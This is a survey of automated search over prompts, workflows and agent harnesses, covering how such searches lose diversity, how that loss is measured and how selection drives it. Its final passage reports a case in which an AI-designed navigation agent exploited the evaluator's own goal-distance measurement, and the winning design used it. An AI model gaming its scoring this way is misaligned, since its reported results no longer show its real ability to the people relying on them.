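# Loss of diversity in automated search over prompts, workflows and agent designs

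## How automated search over prompts, workflows and agent designs works

A large language model produces text in response to a prompt, which contains instructions, the question itself and perhaps a few worked examples. The model's performance depends heavily on the prompt's wording, which people at first tuned by hand. Since about 2023, researchers have increasingly left the tuning to a search program. The program has a language model propose new prompts, scores them on a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a way of marking the answers), keeps the best and repeats. Researchers now use the same procedure to design much larger systems, up to all the software that surrounds a model. A known weakness of the procedure is that it tends to settle early on a few kinds of design and use the rest of the run to refine them.

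### Prompts, workflows and scaffolds

An agent is a language model that works through a task in several steps, usually with tools. In a small coding agent, for example, the model reads a description of a function and drafts it. An ordinary program, with no model in it, runs the draft against some tests. If a test fails, the program sends the draft and the error message back to the model for another try, up to five times. The agent returns the first draft that passes every test.

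*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) used an agent of this kind to write code for a specialised AMD chip. The agent had up to ten attempts, each informed by compiler errors and speed measurements. With GPT-4o and a plain prompt, its code used on average 4.25% of the chip's vector capacity. With a prompt found by automated search, and no other change, it reached 26.85%. The search had tuned that prompt on the same tasks that produced the score, so the gain on new tasks may be smaller.

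In the small coding agent, the prompts are the two requests, "draft this" and "fix this". The workflow is the fixed order of steps: draft the code, test it, and return it to the model if the test fails. *AFlow* (Zhang, Xiang et al., 2024) defines a workflow as a set of nodes joined by edges. Each node is one model call, with its own model, prompt, output format and temperature (which controls how random the output is). The edges determine the order in which nodes run, including any conditions and loops.

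The scaffold is broader still and includes all the code and prompts around the model that determine when it is called, with what input and tools, and what happens to its output. In the example, it includes the code that runs the tests, trims a long error message and counts the attempts. Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, note that many people now call the scaffold a harness. A scaffold can affect an agent's mistakes as well as its successes. Citing controlled comparisons, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Harnesses That Improve Themselves*, report that when one model runs inside different harnesses, its most common failures, such as quitting before testing or repeating a failed command, depend on the harness rather than the model family.

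### The search loop

Nearly every system in this field runs some version of the same loop:

1. Someone supplies seed designs. These might be well-known agents, such as the draft-test-retry agent above, or just a blank template.
2. The program chooses one or more stored designs as parents, usually favouring high scorers.
3. A language model receives the parents, often with their scores and records of their failures, and writes a changed version. It might add a step in which the agent writes extra tests of its own.
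4. The program runs the new version on benchmark tasks and computes a score.
5. The program stores the new version with its score, or throws it away.
6. The program returns to step 2, until the budget runs out or the scores stop rising. The highest scorer is the result.

A candidate is a concrete prompt, workflow or program that passes through the loop. The mutation operator, a term from evolutionary computing, is the procedure in step 3 that turns an existing candidate into a new one. A meta-agent is a language model that writes or edits the designs of other agents. The archive stores past candidates, from which the search draws parents and examples.

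Fitness is the score by which the search ranks candidates. Most often it is an average over tasks. If candidate *c* gives the answer *c*(*x*ᵢ) to task *x*ᵢ, and a marking function μ compares that answer with the key *m*ᵢ and returns a number from 0 to 1, then over *n* tasks

fitness(*c*) = (1/*n*) Σᵢ μ(*c*(*x*ᵢ), *m*ᵢ).

A candidate's average fitness doesn't show which tasks it solved. Suppose there are four tasks. Candidate A solves the first three, B solves only the fourth, and C solves the first two. Ranked by average fitness, the order is A, C, B, so a search that keeps only two candidates would drop B, the only one that can solve the fourth task.

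A Pareto front avoids this. It is the set of candidates that cannot be improved on one objective without losing on another. If each task counts as an objective, A and B are on the front and C is not, because A does everything C does and more. People also use other objectives, typically accuracy and cost, in which case a cheap, fairly good agent and an expensive, very good one can both be on the front.

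Scoring limits how many candidates a search can try, because each candidate agent has to work through a whole set of tasks, sometimes several times. Some of the searches below tried a few dozen candidates, and one tried about a million.

### Searching over prompts

*Promptbreeder* (Fernando, Banarse and colleagues, 2023) describes an early prompt search built at Google DeepMind. It keeps a population of task-prompts, each paired with a mutation-prompt, which is an instruction for rewriting it, such as "Make a variant of the prompt". In the simplest case, a language model receives the mutation-prompt *M* joined to the task-prompt *P* and outputs a new task-prompt, *P*′ = LLM(*M* + *P*). The system rewrites the mutation-prompts in the same way, so the method of mutation also changes during the search. To choose a parent, the system draws two members of the population and compares their fitness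 on a random batch of 100 questions. A mutated copy of the winner then replaces the loser. On a set of school word problems, one of the best prompts it found was little more than the word "SOLUTION", which a person probably wouldn't have arrived at by careful thought. It scored 83.9%.

GEPA (2025) gives the proposing model much more information. It runs a candidate on a small batch of tasks and collects the full transcripts, including output such as compiler messages. A language model reads the transcripts, works out what went wrong and rewrites one prompt. If the new version does better on the same batch, GEPA adds it to the pool and scores it on a larger validation set. It then draws the next parent from a Pareto front over individual tasks, as in the A, B and C example.

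### Searching over workflows and agent programs

AFlow searches over workflows written as code. Its archive is a tree in which every node is a complete workflow and the root is a nearly empty template. In each round, the system picks either the root or one of the top-scoring workflows, and a language model makes one change to it, such as adding a step or editing a prompt. AFlow runs the result five times on the validation tasks and records whether the change helped, so that it does not repeat a failed change when it picks the same parent again. The experiments ran for at most 20 rounds. On a benchmark of short Python exercises, AFlow found a workflow that generates tests and runs them, much like the coding agent above and designs that people had already made by hand.

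*Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (ADAS; Hu, Lu and Clune, 2024) removed most of the remaining limits on what a candidate can be. In its algorithm, Meta Agent Search, a meta-agent writes each agent as a Python function. Python can express any computation, so the search space in principle contains every possible agent. The archive starts with familiar hand-made designs. The meta-agent reads the archive, describes a new idea, implements it, and reviews its own design twice for novelty. If the code crashes, the meta-agent can try up to five times to fix it. The finished agent enters the archive with its score, whether good or bad. Low-scoring ideas therefore stay available, whereas in Promptbreeder a copy of the winner overwrites the loser.

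Hu and colleagues ran 25 rounds of search on a set of grid puzzles. In the third round, the meta-agent produced a design that generates several answers, refines them and combines the best. Later designs tended to reuse that pattern.

It is less clear how well the method works. Hu and colleagues found that its agents beat the hand-made ones by wide margins. When Zhang and colleagues compared it with AFlow, it averaged 67.2% over six benchmarks, below the 72.8% that the same model reached without a workflow.

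### Searching over programs in general

The loop also works without agents. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, used it to look for mathematical constructions, in a system called FunSearch. The user writes an evaluation function and a skeleton program that is missing one crucial function. FunSearch takes two programs from its database, favouring high scorers, shows them to the model in order of score, and prompts it to write the next in the series. It discards programs that crash or run too long. Scoring took little compute, and the results required on the order of a million samples. One resulting program generates 512 points in an eight-dimensional grid with no three in a line, more than anyone had found before.

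Its successor, AlphaEvolve, edits whole files with hundreds of lines of code, while FunSearch edits only ten or twenty lines, and it needs thousands of samples instead of millions. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe a simple loop: sample a parent and some other programs as inspiration, build a prompt, have the model write an edit, apply it, score the result and store it. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 complex matrices with 48 multiplications, the first improvement in that setting in 56 years. It can also track several scores at once, which Novikov and colleagues found often helped even when they cared about only one. They suspect that programs that excel on different scores are built differently, and that seeing more varied examples leads the model to propose more varied programs. Both systems store programs in databases meant to preserve variety.

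### What had succeeded them by late 2026

These systems are now more starting points for newer work than the state of the art. Google Cloud offers AlphaEvolve as a product (*Overview of AlphaEvolve*), and its open-source counterparts include OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and *CodeEvolve* (2025). ADAS and AFlow serve as baselines for newer methods such as *GRAFT* (Ebrahimi, Islam and colleagues, 2026). GRAFT keeps just five agent programs, has a language model combine two of them at a time, and retains the five fittest after each round. With the same model throughout, it averaged 82.0% over six benchmark settings, against 71.5% for AFlow and 67.1% for ADAS.

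The larger change is in what the search can alter. Shah and Kathrotia distinguish three generations: people tuning harnesses by hand, then automated search over prompts and workflows, then search over the harness code. A second-generation search could reword the coding agent's retry request or rearrange its steps. The third generation can also rewrite the code that trims the error message, or add a check that stops the agent from finishing before it has run the tests.

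*Meta-Harness* (2026) is the best-known example. A coding agent reads the source code, scores and full execution records of earlier harnesses and writes new ones. Shah and Kathrotia report that the search stalls near its starting point if the agent can read only scores or short summaries instead of the full records. The number of candidates can be very small. When *HERO* (2026) adapted Meta-Harness to four programming benchmarks, GPT-5 wrote three harnesses per round for 4 to 11 rounds, or 12 to 33 in total.

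Other 2026 systems have no outside proposer. In some, an agent patches its own harness, as the Darwin Gödel Machine does. *Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* (2026) trains the model's weights and changes its harness together.

### When a search settles

Premature convergence is when a search settles on one kind of solution while better kinds remain within reach of its budget. For example, a search for a coding agent might settle on draft-test-retry when ten more rounds spent on agents that write their own tests first would have found one that solves more tasks. Every search settles eventually, and often this is fine. If draft-test-retry is the best agent the budget could have found, stopping there is not premature.

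Scores stop rising both when a search has nothing better left to find and when it has stalled before finding something better. AFlow stops when the average score of its top workflows has not risen for a set number of rounds, and a rule like this ends the search in either case. Telling the two cases apart takes a second search, with the same starting point and budget, that finds something better.

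Automatic Prompt Engineer, a forerunner of Promptbreeder, dropped repeated rounds of search because "the quality seems to stabilize after three rounds". Fernando and colleagues attributed this plateau to diminishing returns and lost diversity. Their own system, Promptbreeder, scored higher with the same underlying model, at 83.9% against 77.9% on the school word problems. But the two systems differ in so many ways that the comparison can't show diversity was the reason.

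Agrawal and colleagues ran a cleaner test, changing only how GEPA chooses the parent prompt. They compared the Pareto method with a greedy version that always builds on the current best prompt. In the run they illustrate, the greedy version found one improvement, then used up its budget trying to refine it without success. Over four benchmarks, it averaged 54.9%, against 61.3% for the Pareto version on the same budget and 48.8% for the original prompts. On one benchmark, it scored below the original prompts. These results come from one small model (Qwen3 8B) and only four benchmarks, so the size of the gap may not carry over to other settings.

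A search that settles too soon can end with a lower-scoring design. It may also miss designs that are safer and equally capable. If many organisations deploy agents descended from the same few designs, those agents may share the same failures.

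## How loss of diversity is measured

Whether a search has lost diversity depends on which feature of the candidates is compared: their text, their structure, their behaviour, or their principle, meaning the design idea that a family of candidates shares. A hundred versions of the small coding agent could differ in every prompt and still all draft a function, test it and retry. Their wording would be varied, but they would all share one design idea.

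### Text, structure and behaviour

Text is the cheapest level to measure. A common method cuts each program into overlapping runs of five tokens (words, numbers or symbols) and compares the resulting sets. If *B*(*x*) is the set for program *x*, then

distance(*x*, *y*) = 1 − |*B*(*x*) ∩ *B*(*y*)| / |*B*(*x*) ∪ *B*(*y*)|,

which is 0 for identical sets and 1 for sets with nothing in common. The average over all pairs is the code diversity of the population. Renaming every variable raises it, although the programs still do the same thing.

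Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026), in *Mutation Without Variation*, avoid this problem by reducing each program to a skeleton. Their programs steer an agent around a grid. "If there is a wall ahead, turn left, otherwise move forward" and "if there is a hazard on the left, do nothing, otherwise turn right" both become "if [test], [action], otherwise [action]". They then count distinct programs and distinct skeletons, and the two counts can differ widely. When a language model rewrote a program 300 times with no selection, it mostly returned to skeletons it had already used.

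Comparing code structure can also mislead. In *Rethinking Code Similarity for Automated Algorithm Design with LLMs*, Zhang and Lu (2026) describe two route-planning programs that differ only in a single function, which picks the nearest unvisited city in one and the farthest in the other. A comparison of their syntax trees, which represent the structure of the code, rates them identical. Conversely, recursive and iterative versions of the same sorting method take the same steps but have very different code. Zhang and Lu's measure, BehaveSim, instead compares the sequences of partial solutions that two algorithms produce. It gave a similarity of 1.00 to all six pairs of equivalent implementations, where a standard text measure averaged 0.42. It was less effective at separating different algorithms, since a nearest-versus-farthest pair still scored 0.70, and it only works for algorithms that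 build or improve a solution step by step. Still, it seems useful. When Zhang and Lu used it to keep behaviour varied in FunSearch, the best route-planner's gap to the best-known solution fell from 25.2% to 17.4%, averaged over three runs.

The handiest record of an agent's behaviour is which tasks it gets right. El, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2025), in *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design*, write each agent's scores as a list with one entry per task and take the cosine similarity between lists. If right answers score 1 and wrong ones 0, this is the number of tasks both agents solve, divided by the square root of the product of their totals. As El and colleagues point out, the measure makes strong agents look alike. If two agents each solve 90 of 100 tasks and never fail on the same one, they share 80 successes, so their similarity is 80/90, or 0.89. Two weak agents that each solve 10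 tasks, with none in common, have a similarity of 0. The Hamming distance, which counts the tasks that exactly one of the two agents solves, is 20 in both cases. El and colleagues checked their results against it and found similar trends. They also report coverage, the share of tasks that at least one agent in the pool solves.

### The effective number of principles

Once someone has sorted candidates into kinds, the obvious measure is the number of kinds. But this gives a principle that appears once as much weight as a principle that appears fifty times. Ecologists have the same problem with rare species, and their solution is an effective number. If a share *p*ᵢ of the candidates follows principle *i*, then

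*N* = exp(−Σᵢ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ).

A population with an effective number of *h* is as diverse as one made up of *h* equally common kinds (*Applications of the Vendi score in genomic epidemiology*, 2025).

If 49 of 50 candidates follow one principle and the remaining candidate follows another, the shares are 0.98 and 0.02. The Shannon entropy is −0.98 × ln 0.98 − 0.02 × ln 0.02 ≈ 0.020 + 0.078 = 0.098. The population therefore has exp(0.098) ≈ 1.1 effective principles, compared with exactly 2 for an even split of 25 and 25.

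This formula treats any two kinds as equally different, and someone has to sort the items into kinds first. *The Vendi Score* (2022) avoids both problems by starting from the similarity of every pair of items. It arranges the similarities in a matrix, divides the matrix by the number of items and applies the same formula to the resulting eigenvalues. A score of *m* means the sample is as diverse as *m* completely dissimilar items.

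The choice of formula can change the measured diversity considerably. *One Tool, One Taste?* (2026) reports that 73 website designs, sorted into groups, amount to 8.0 effective designs by the formula above and 6.0 by a variant that gives more weight to the common groups. A version of the Vendi score gives 12.0 for images of the full pages and up to 16.3 for images of only the top of each page.

Average distance between pairs remains the most popular summary of diversity for text, but it is a poor one. A large population split evenly between two designs at distance 1 has an average distance of about 0.5. The same population spread evenly over ten designs, each at distance 0.5 from the others, has an average of only 0.45, despite containing five times as many designs. In *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) tested 21 measures that use embeddings, the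 lists of numbers a model uses to represent a text's meaning. They built sets of 10,000 Wikipedia sentences that varied in the number of topics, how evenly the sentences were spread over the topics, or how different the topics were. Several measures, including the Vendi score, did better than average distance on all three. No measure responded to only one of the three, and some did much better or worse with a different embedding model.

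### A diagnosis at the level of principles

Ran, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *An Important Bottleneck in LLM Optimizers*, used the effective number to ask whether searches that stop improving have got stuck on a few principles. They model the search as drawing its next candidate *x* from a mixture:

*q*(*x* | *H*) = Σₚ *P*(*p* | *H*) · *q*(*x* | *p*, *H*).

Given its history so far, *H*, the search in effect picks a principle *p* with probability *P*(*p* | *H*) and then writes a candidate that follows it. Principle-level collapse means that these probabilities have become concentrated on a few principles and stopped changing, though the candidates may still change.

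Nobody can observe the probabilities directly. Ran and colleagues estimate them from the best candidates found so far (50 for most tasks, 10 for one), using a descriptor, which is a measured feature of a candidate other than its fitness. They then check three conditions:

- **Gap.** The best candidate is still far worse than a known reference solution.
- **Narrowing.** The effective number is below a cutoff.
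- **Plateau.** The best score almost stops rising with at least 30% of the budget left.

A run that meets all three criteria gets "strong support" for collapse. A run with a large gap that meets only one of the other two generally gets "limited support". A run without a large gap gets "not established", no matter how narrow the search has become.

They applied this to three kinds of task. In the first, the search designs drug-like molecules, scored on five properties, with a budget of 5,000 evaluations. The descriptor is the molecule's core of rings and the links between them, which chemists call a scaffold (unrelated to an agent's scaffold). In the second, the search picks five nodes from a 217-node network model of a residence hall, whose average state should track that of the whole network. The third task is to write fast GPU kernels, the low-level programs that run on graphics chips,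 for four operations used in language models. A language model labels each kernel by its computational route, such as padding the data into a single large matrix multiplication, or splitting it into blocks, processing them in parallel and merging the results.

| Task | Large gap | Narrow | Strong | Limited | Not established |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecules | best score below 4.3 (best known: 4.70) | at most 3 effective cores | 23 | 13 | 4 |
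| Network nodes | at least twice the error of a published set | at most 31.9 effective nodes | 13 | 6 | 6 |
| GPU kernels | at least twice the running time of expert code | at most 2 effective routes | 53 | 18 | 25 |

Of the 161 runs that could be assessed, 78.3% showed support for collapse and 55.3% strong support.

The runs came from four optimizers. ExLLM is an evolutionary search that keeps a running summary of lessons for the model, and Ran and colleagues used it with five language models. ReEvo has the model reflect on earlier results. MCCE combines several models and trains one of them during the search. PiEvo writes its principles as text and revises them when results are unexpected. MCCE and ReEvo ran only on molecules.

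On molecules, ExLLM's effective number of cores fell from around 40 to between 1.2 and 2.6, depending on the model. The average chemical difference between molecules was still 0.46 to 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1, so by that measure the search looked fairly varied. The kernels fell to between 1.03 and 1.14 effective routes, while five-token code diversity stayed between 0.55 and 0.72 for three of the four main models. On the network task, ExLLM's own notes show the narrowing. In one run, the saved lessons included an instruction to choose all five nodes from a list of eight.

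New routes that start badly get little further work. In the kernel runs, a new route whose first kernel beat the best so far received a median of 59 more kernels. If the first kernel was more than twice as slow as the best so far, the median was one. Yet a route that starts slowly can still produce the fastest kernel. The expert's route turned up 18 times, 16 of them behind the best so far, and in 11 cases it later produced the run's fastest kernel. The link between a slow first kernel and little further work is only a correlation, as a bad first attempt may also be a sign that the model can't implement the route.

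Two control tasks show that narrowing can be harmless. One was a 62-node network of dolphins, small enough to check every possible choice of nodes. The searches narrowed on it too, but their average errors came within about 5% of the optimum. The other was a simple kernel. All 25 ExLLM runs on it beat the expert code by more than a factor of two, even though 24 of them ended with at most two effective routes. The 161 runs don't include these controls.

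None of the optimizers searched for prompts, workflows or agents, so the percentages may not carry over to those searches. However, *The Meta-Agent Challenge* (2026) describes similar behaviour in weaker meta-agents. They committed early to a design with limited potential and used their remaining iterations to work on small errors in it.

### Tests of remedies

The usual response to a stalled search is to add variety. Ran and colleagues tried this in 65 runs of a search over molecules, with a higher temperature, more proposals that ignore the parents, web search, two models proposing together, and MCCE. Of these runs, 73.8% still showed evidence of collapse, and 53.8% showed strong evidence. Only four runs scored above 4.6, the range where the reference molecules score.

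Those shares are lower than for ordinary ExLLM with its four main models, where 19 of 20 runs showed support and 16 showed strong support. Web search accounts for much of the difference, with strong support in 9 of 20 runs. But the scores changed little. The average best score was 4.03 for ordinary ExLLM, 4.05 with more independent proposals and 4.11 with web search, against a reference of 4.70. Higher temperature averaged 4.09 on the three models that allow it. MCCE did best, at 4.29, though its final molecules were just as concentrated. GPT-4o paired with Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 4.17, slightly below the 4.19 for GPT-4o alone.

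In another experiment, the search received a better principle as a hint, which described the kind of molecule to look for without naming one. When the hint came after 40% of the budget had been used, DeepSeek's average rose from 4.00 to 4.70, matching the score of the best molecule known, and Claude Sonnet 5's rose from 3.98 to 4.49. GPT-5.4 and Qwen did not improve. Giving the hint at the start raised GPT-5.4's average from 4.05 to 4.26 but still did not help Qwen.

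Naming the expert's strategy at the start made 14 of 46 kernel runs faster and 21 slower. Warning the model only that searches on this problem tend to settle early, and that it should try a fundamentally different approach, made 28 of 48 runs faster and 12 slower. A model can evidently adopt the expert's strategy and still write a slow kernel.

The hints also help to show whether the gap comes from searches settling too soon or from the limits of the model's ability. With hints about where to look, DeepSeek could make far better molecules within its budget, which is good evidence that its ordinary runs had settled too soon. There is no such evidence for Qwen on molecules, where the gap may partly reflect the limits of the model's ability.

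### How far the verdict depends on thresholds and descriptors

The cutoffs are working choices, and some runs fall just above or below them. One molecular run missed the narrowing cutoff of 3 with an effective number of 3.01. Another reached its plateau with 29.5% of the budget left, below the 30% cutoff.

Ran and colleagues varied the kernel cutoffs over 82 ExLLM runs, of which 49 met all three conditions at the default settings. Raising the narrowing cutoff from 1.5 to 3 effective routes only increased the count from 47 to 50, because most runs had narrowed to almost exactly one route. Changing the plateau rule had a larger effect, with 55 runs qualifying if 20% of the budget has to remain and 36 if 50% has to remain. The finding that many kernel searches narrow is therefore robust, but the share that counts as collapsed could reasonably be from 44% to 67%.

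The 78.3% figure calls for more caution than the 55.3% figure because limited support can rest on a large gap and a long plateau, without any measured narrowing. Four of Qwen's five runs on the residence hall network fall into this category, although its best solutions still drew on about 99 effective nodes on average. These runs stalled, but nothing shows that a shortage of principles was the cause.

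The references are also hard to match. The best-known molecule is the best result from 100 earlier runs. A single run has converged prematurely only if it missed a better result that it could have found within its own budget, and falling short of the best-known molecule doesn't show that it did.

A badly chosen descriptor can hide narrowing. PiEvo's best 50 molecules had about 31 effective cores on average, which looks diverse. In one run, however, 90.4% of the last 1,000 attempts followed a single strategy, building molecules around a large ring. That run stalled at 3.90 with 74% of its budget left. Ran and colleagues caught this because PiEvo records its principles in text, so they could check the principles as well as the molecules. The other optimizers keep no such complete record, so similar narrowing in them could go unnoticed. No second annotator independently labelled the strategies,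 which is a weakness of the check.

### Following lineages through a run

All of these measures describe a set of candidates at one moment, so they don't show which candidates led to the winner. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, May 2026) presents a framework for this. Its dataset, EvoTrace, covers 121 runs from four search systems, including GEPA and OpenEvolve, on 16 mathematics and programming tasks, and stores every program with its parent, prompt and score. Its replay tool, EvoReplay, can restart a search from any recorded point and change something.

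In runs of 100 iterations, the lineage from the starting program to the final best program has a median length of six edits on the mathematics tasks and four on the programming tasks. Most iterations therefore go to branches that contribute nothing to the best program. This is not in itself a loss of diversity, since any search that explores will produce such branches.

The edits themselves are better evidence of narrowing. In the median run, about 30% of the lines the model adds are ones that the same lineage had deleted earlier, typically five iterations before. In one run, the search set a cooling rate of 0.99992, then removed and restored it twice. The share of such lines rises during 118 of the 121 runs. However, the definition in the appendix also includes lines that differ only in a number and changes to comments or spacing, so exact repetition of working code is probably less common.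 A measure that compares each program only with its parent would count all of these edits as variation.

Pelleriti and colleagues also used a language model to sort the edits into nine types, and its labels agreed well with a human's on a sample of 200. The most common type was changing numerical settings. Edits that replaced a core part of the algorithm or made the code more efficient were more likely to raise the score, but they were less common.

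Researchers tested the value of late edits by taking programs from the middle of mathematics runs, freezing their structure and letting a standard optimizer adjust only the numbers, with 24 evaluations per program. In 13 of 15 cases, this matched or beat the best score of the entire run. In those cases, the later iterations improved the score no more than tuning an earlier program would have, however many new programs they produced.

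## How selection removes variety

A search loses some variety because it keeps some candidates and drops others. This would happen even if random edits replaced the language model. Researchers in evolutionary computing worked out much of the mathematics of this loss decades before anyone searched over prompts.

### Takeover by the leader

Suppose a population holds 100 prompts, one of them slightly better than the rest. To fill the next generation, the search draws two prompts at random, copies the better one, and does this 100 times. This is tournament selection with a tournament size of 2. Larger tournaments favour high scorers more strongly. Miller and Goldberg call the strength of this preference "selection pressure" in *Genetic Algorithms, Tournament Selection, and the Effects of Noise*.

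Goldberg and Deb, in *A Comparative Analysis of Selection Schemes Used in Genetic Algorithms*, calculated how fast the leader's copies spread. Let *Q* be the share of the population that isn't a copy of the leader. A tournament of size *s* produces another non-copy only if all *s* prompts come from that share, which has probability *Q*ˢ. So each generation raises *Q* to the power *s*. If the leader starts as one prompt among *N*, then *Q* starts at 1 − 1/*N*, and the number of generations until only one non-copy remains is about

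*t* = (ln *N* + ln ln *N*) / ln *s*.

For *N* = 100 and *s* = 2, this is (4.61 + 1.53)/0.69, or about 9 generations. With *s* = 7, it is about 3. The loss is hard to anticipate because it starts slowly. With tournaments of two, the leader's copies make up only 15% of the population after four generations, but 47% after six and 92% after eight.

The size of the lead doesn't appear in the formula, because a tournament depends only on which prompt scores higher. A prompt ahead by a tenth of a point takes over as fast as one ahead by twenty.

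Some selection rules remove variety even faster. Genitor, an early genetic algorithm, adds one new candidate at a time and always deletes the worst. Goldberg and Deb found that under this rule, copies of the best candidate can at first multiply about 7.4 times per generation, compared with 2 times under tournaments of two. They suspected that Genitor's designer turned to large or multiple populations because of the resulting premature convergence. GRAFT also deletes the least fit, keeping only its five fittest agents after each round.

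The formula describes selection alone. A real search also edits the copies, but after a takeover they would all descend from one prompt and share its basic principle, unless an edit had changed it. From then on, new principles can come only from the mutation operator.

### Loss by chance

Variety also shrinks by chance when no candidate is better than any other, an effect biologists call genetic drift. If a search fills the next generation with 20 random draws, with replacement, from 20 equally good prompts, the chance that a given prompt is never drawn is (19/20)²⁰, or about 0.36. On average, about seven of the 20 prompts disappear in one generation.

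Let *H* be the probability that two randomly drawn prompts differ. In the new generation, two prompts are copies of the same parent with probability 1/*N*. Otherwise, they are as likely to differ as before. Each generation therefore multiplies *H* by (1 − 1/*N*), and half the variety is gone after about *N* ln 2 generations, or 14 for *N* = 20. *Population genetics* (2024) derives the same law for genes, with 2*N* in place of *N* because each individual carries two copies. Drift would take about 1.4 million generations to halve the genetic variety in a population of a million, but agent searches often keep only a few dozen candidates or fewer.

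The speed of drift also depends on how the program draws candidates. *Genetic Drift in Genetic Algorithm Selection Schemes* (Rogers and Prügel-Bennett) derives exact rates for several methods. *Analysis of selection noise in genetic algorithms* (Gulayeva, Borrego-Díaz and Sancho-Caparrini, 2025) describes two extremes. In roulette-wheel selection, every draw is independent, so a candidate that should get one copy may get none or many. Stochastic universal selection uses one random number to place evenly spaced picks, so a candidate that should get one copy gets exactly one, and no candidates are lost when all are equally fit.

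Gulayeva and colleagues also note that drift can cause premature convergence when selection pressure is low, so weakening selection to slow a takeover does not by itself preserve variety. *Fitness Uniform Optimization* points out that, without enough mutation, a population ends up with a single genome even when there is no selection pressure.

ADAS and AFlow prevent this kind of loss by keeping archives, but an archived design can still go unused. AFlow, for example, builds only on its starting template and its top-scoring workflows.

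### When the way forward starts with a lower score

Selection can also remove exactly the candidates that a search needs. Here is an invented example. A coding agent writes one draft per task and solves 60 of 100 tasks. The search tries two additions:

- **A checker.** A second model call withholds drafts that it judges to be wrong. It catches 30 of the 40 bad drafts but also withholds 6 good ones. The agent has nothing to offer in their place, so it now solves 54 tasks.
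- **A retry.** The agent always writes a second draft and returns that one. It fails on 10 tasks that it used to solve and solves 8 that it used to fail, for a total of 58.

With both additions, the agent writes a second draft only when the checker rejects the first. The checker passes 54 good drafts and wrongly rejects 6. If second drafts succeed at the same rates as before, they will be good in 5 of those 6 cases and in 6 of the 30 cases where the checker rejected a bad draft, which brings the total to 65 good drafts.

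A greedy search that makes one addition at a time and keeps only improvements rejects the checker and the retry separately, so it never tries them together. A language model could propose both in one edit, which is an advantage over random mutation, but AFlow prompts the model for only one change per round.

Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, call a problem deceptive when following the score leads the search away from the goal. They tested this with simulated robots in two mazes. A small neural network steered each robot, and the robot's fitness depended on how close to the goal it finished. In the harder maze, dead ends ran close to the goal, and the real route first led away from it. Selection by fitness solved this maze in 3 of 40 runs, and random selection solved it in 4. The search solved it in 39 runs when it ignored the goal and rewarded robots for finishing where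 no earlier robot had.

The fitness score was therefore no more useful than chance in that maze, although it seems a sensible measure of progress. But ignoring the score doesn't always work. When Lehman and Stanley removed two outer walls, so that robots could wander into empty space, rewarding robots for finishing in new places solved the maze in only 5 of 100 runs, while rewarding fitness solved it in 2.

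They built the mazes to be deceptive, so the results don't show how common deception is in agent design. *Automating the Design of Embodied Agent Architectures* (Zhou, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives a hint. It adapted ADAS and AFlow to redesign agents that control robots, mostly in simulation. AFlow's best version of one navigation agent combined three edits. On new test episodes, one edit alone raised the success rate by 5.2 points, another lowered it by 0.2 and the third lowered it by 3.6. Those effects add up to a gain of 1.4 points, but the agent with all three gained 6.6. Each figure is an average of only three noisy passes, but together they suggest that an edit that does harm by itself can be harmless or even useful in combination. The expert's slow-starting strategy in the GPU kernel searches is a similar case.

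### Lucky scores

A benchmark score is an estimate of an agent's true accuracy. If that accuracy is 60% and the benchmark has 250 tasks, the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 250) ≈ 0.031, so the measured score will typically be about 3 points too high or too low. The standard error of the difference between two such agents is about 4.4 points if their errors are independent, so a lead of two or three points is often luck. Testing both agents on the same tasks usually helps, because neither gets a harder set, but the model's answers still vary from run to run.

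Picking the best of many agents adds to the loss of diversity. If 20 agents all have a true accuracy of 60% and independent errors, the top scorer will score about 66% on average. The search then builds on that agent, though it's no better than the other 19. Since takeover depends only on the order of the scores, one lucky score can be enough to eliminate the others.

To measure this noise, Zhou and colleagues took the design that AFlow had selected for another navigation agent, SmartWay, and reran it three times on the same 100 episodes. It succeeded on 43%, 32% and 41% of them. The design that ADAS selected for SmartWay beat the original by 4.0 points on the episodes used in the search but scored 9.0 points below it on new episodes.

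Halving the standard error takes four times as many tasks. The original AFlow scores every workflow five times to reduce noise in the score. Zhou and colleagues ran only one pass per candidate during the search because 100 simulated episodes took one to two hours. More careful scoring leaves less of the search budget for trying new designs.

### How ADAS and AFlow choose parents

The rule for choosing parents sets how strongly all this affects a search. The two rules in Zhou and colleagues' adaptations are very different.

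Their ADAS always edits the most recent design that ran successfully, whatever its score. The meta-agent receives the whole archive, so scores can still influence its edits. A bad change carries over into later designs until an edit removes it.

Their AFlow draws the parent from a shortlist of four, which always includes the starting design. With probability λ it picks from the list evenly, and otherwise it favours high scores. If *s*(*c*) is the success rate of candidate *c* as a fraction, then

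*P*(*c*) = λ/4 + (1 − λ) · exp(100α·*s*(*c*)) / Σ exp(100α·*s*(*c*′)),

where the sum runs over the shortlist. Zhou and colleagues used α = 0.2 and λ = 0.3, the defaults in AFlow's published code. The AFlow paper itself gives 0.4 and 0.2. The table works out both settings for four invented scores.

| Score | Chance of being the parent (code settings) | Chance with the paper's settings | Code settings, if the leader had scored 55% |
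|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 43% | 64% | 59% |
| 46% | 24% | 17% | 16% |
| 45% | 21% | 13% | 15% |
| 40% (starting design) | 12% | 6% | 10% |

If luck adds five points to the leader's score, its chance of being selected rises from 43% to 59%. The SmartWay design scored 43% on one pass and 32% on another. Under the code settings, the score-based part of the formula gives the first result nine times the weight of the second, even though both come from the same design.

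The even draw gives every design on the shortlist at least a 7.5% chance of being picked, but a design that falls off the list has no chance, however different it is. In the invented coding example, the agent with only a checker could serve as a stepping stone while it stayed on the list, but a few ordinary improvements would push it off.

Selection can also spread designs that exploit a flaw in the scoring. In the SmartWay run, an AFlow candidate gained access to the evaluator's own measurement of the distance to the goal, which a real robot wouldn't have. Eleven of the run's designs used that measurement, including the winner.

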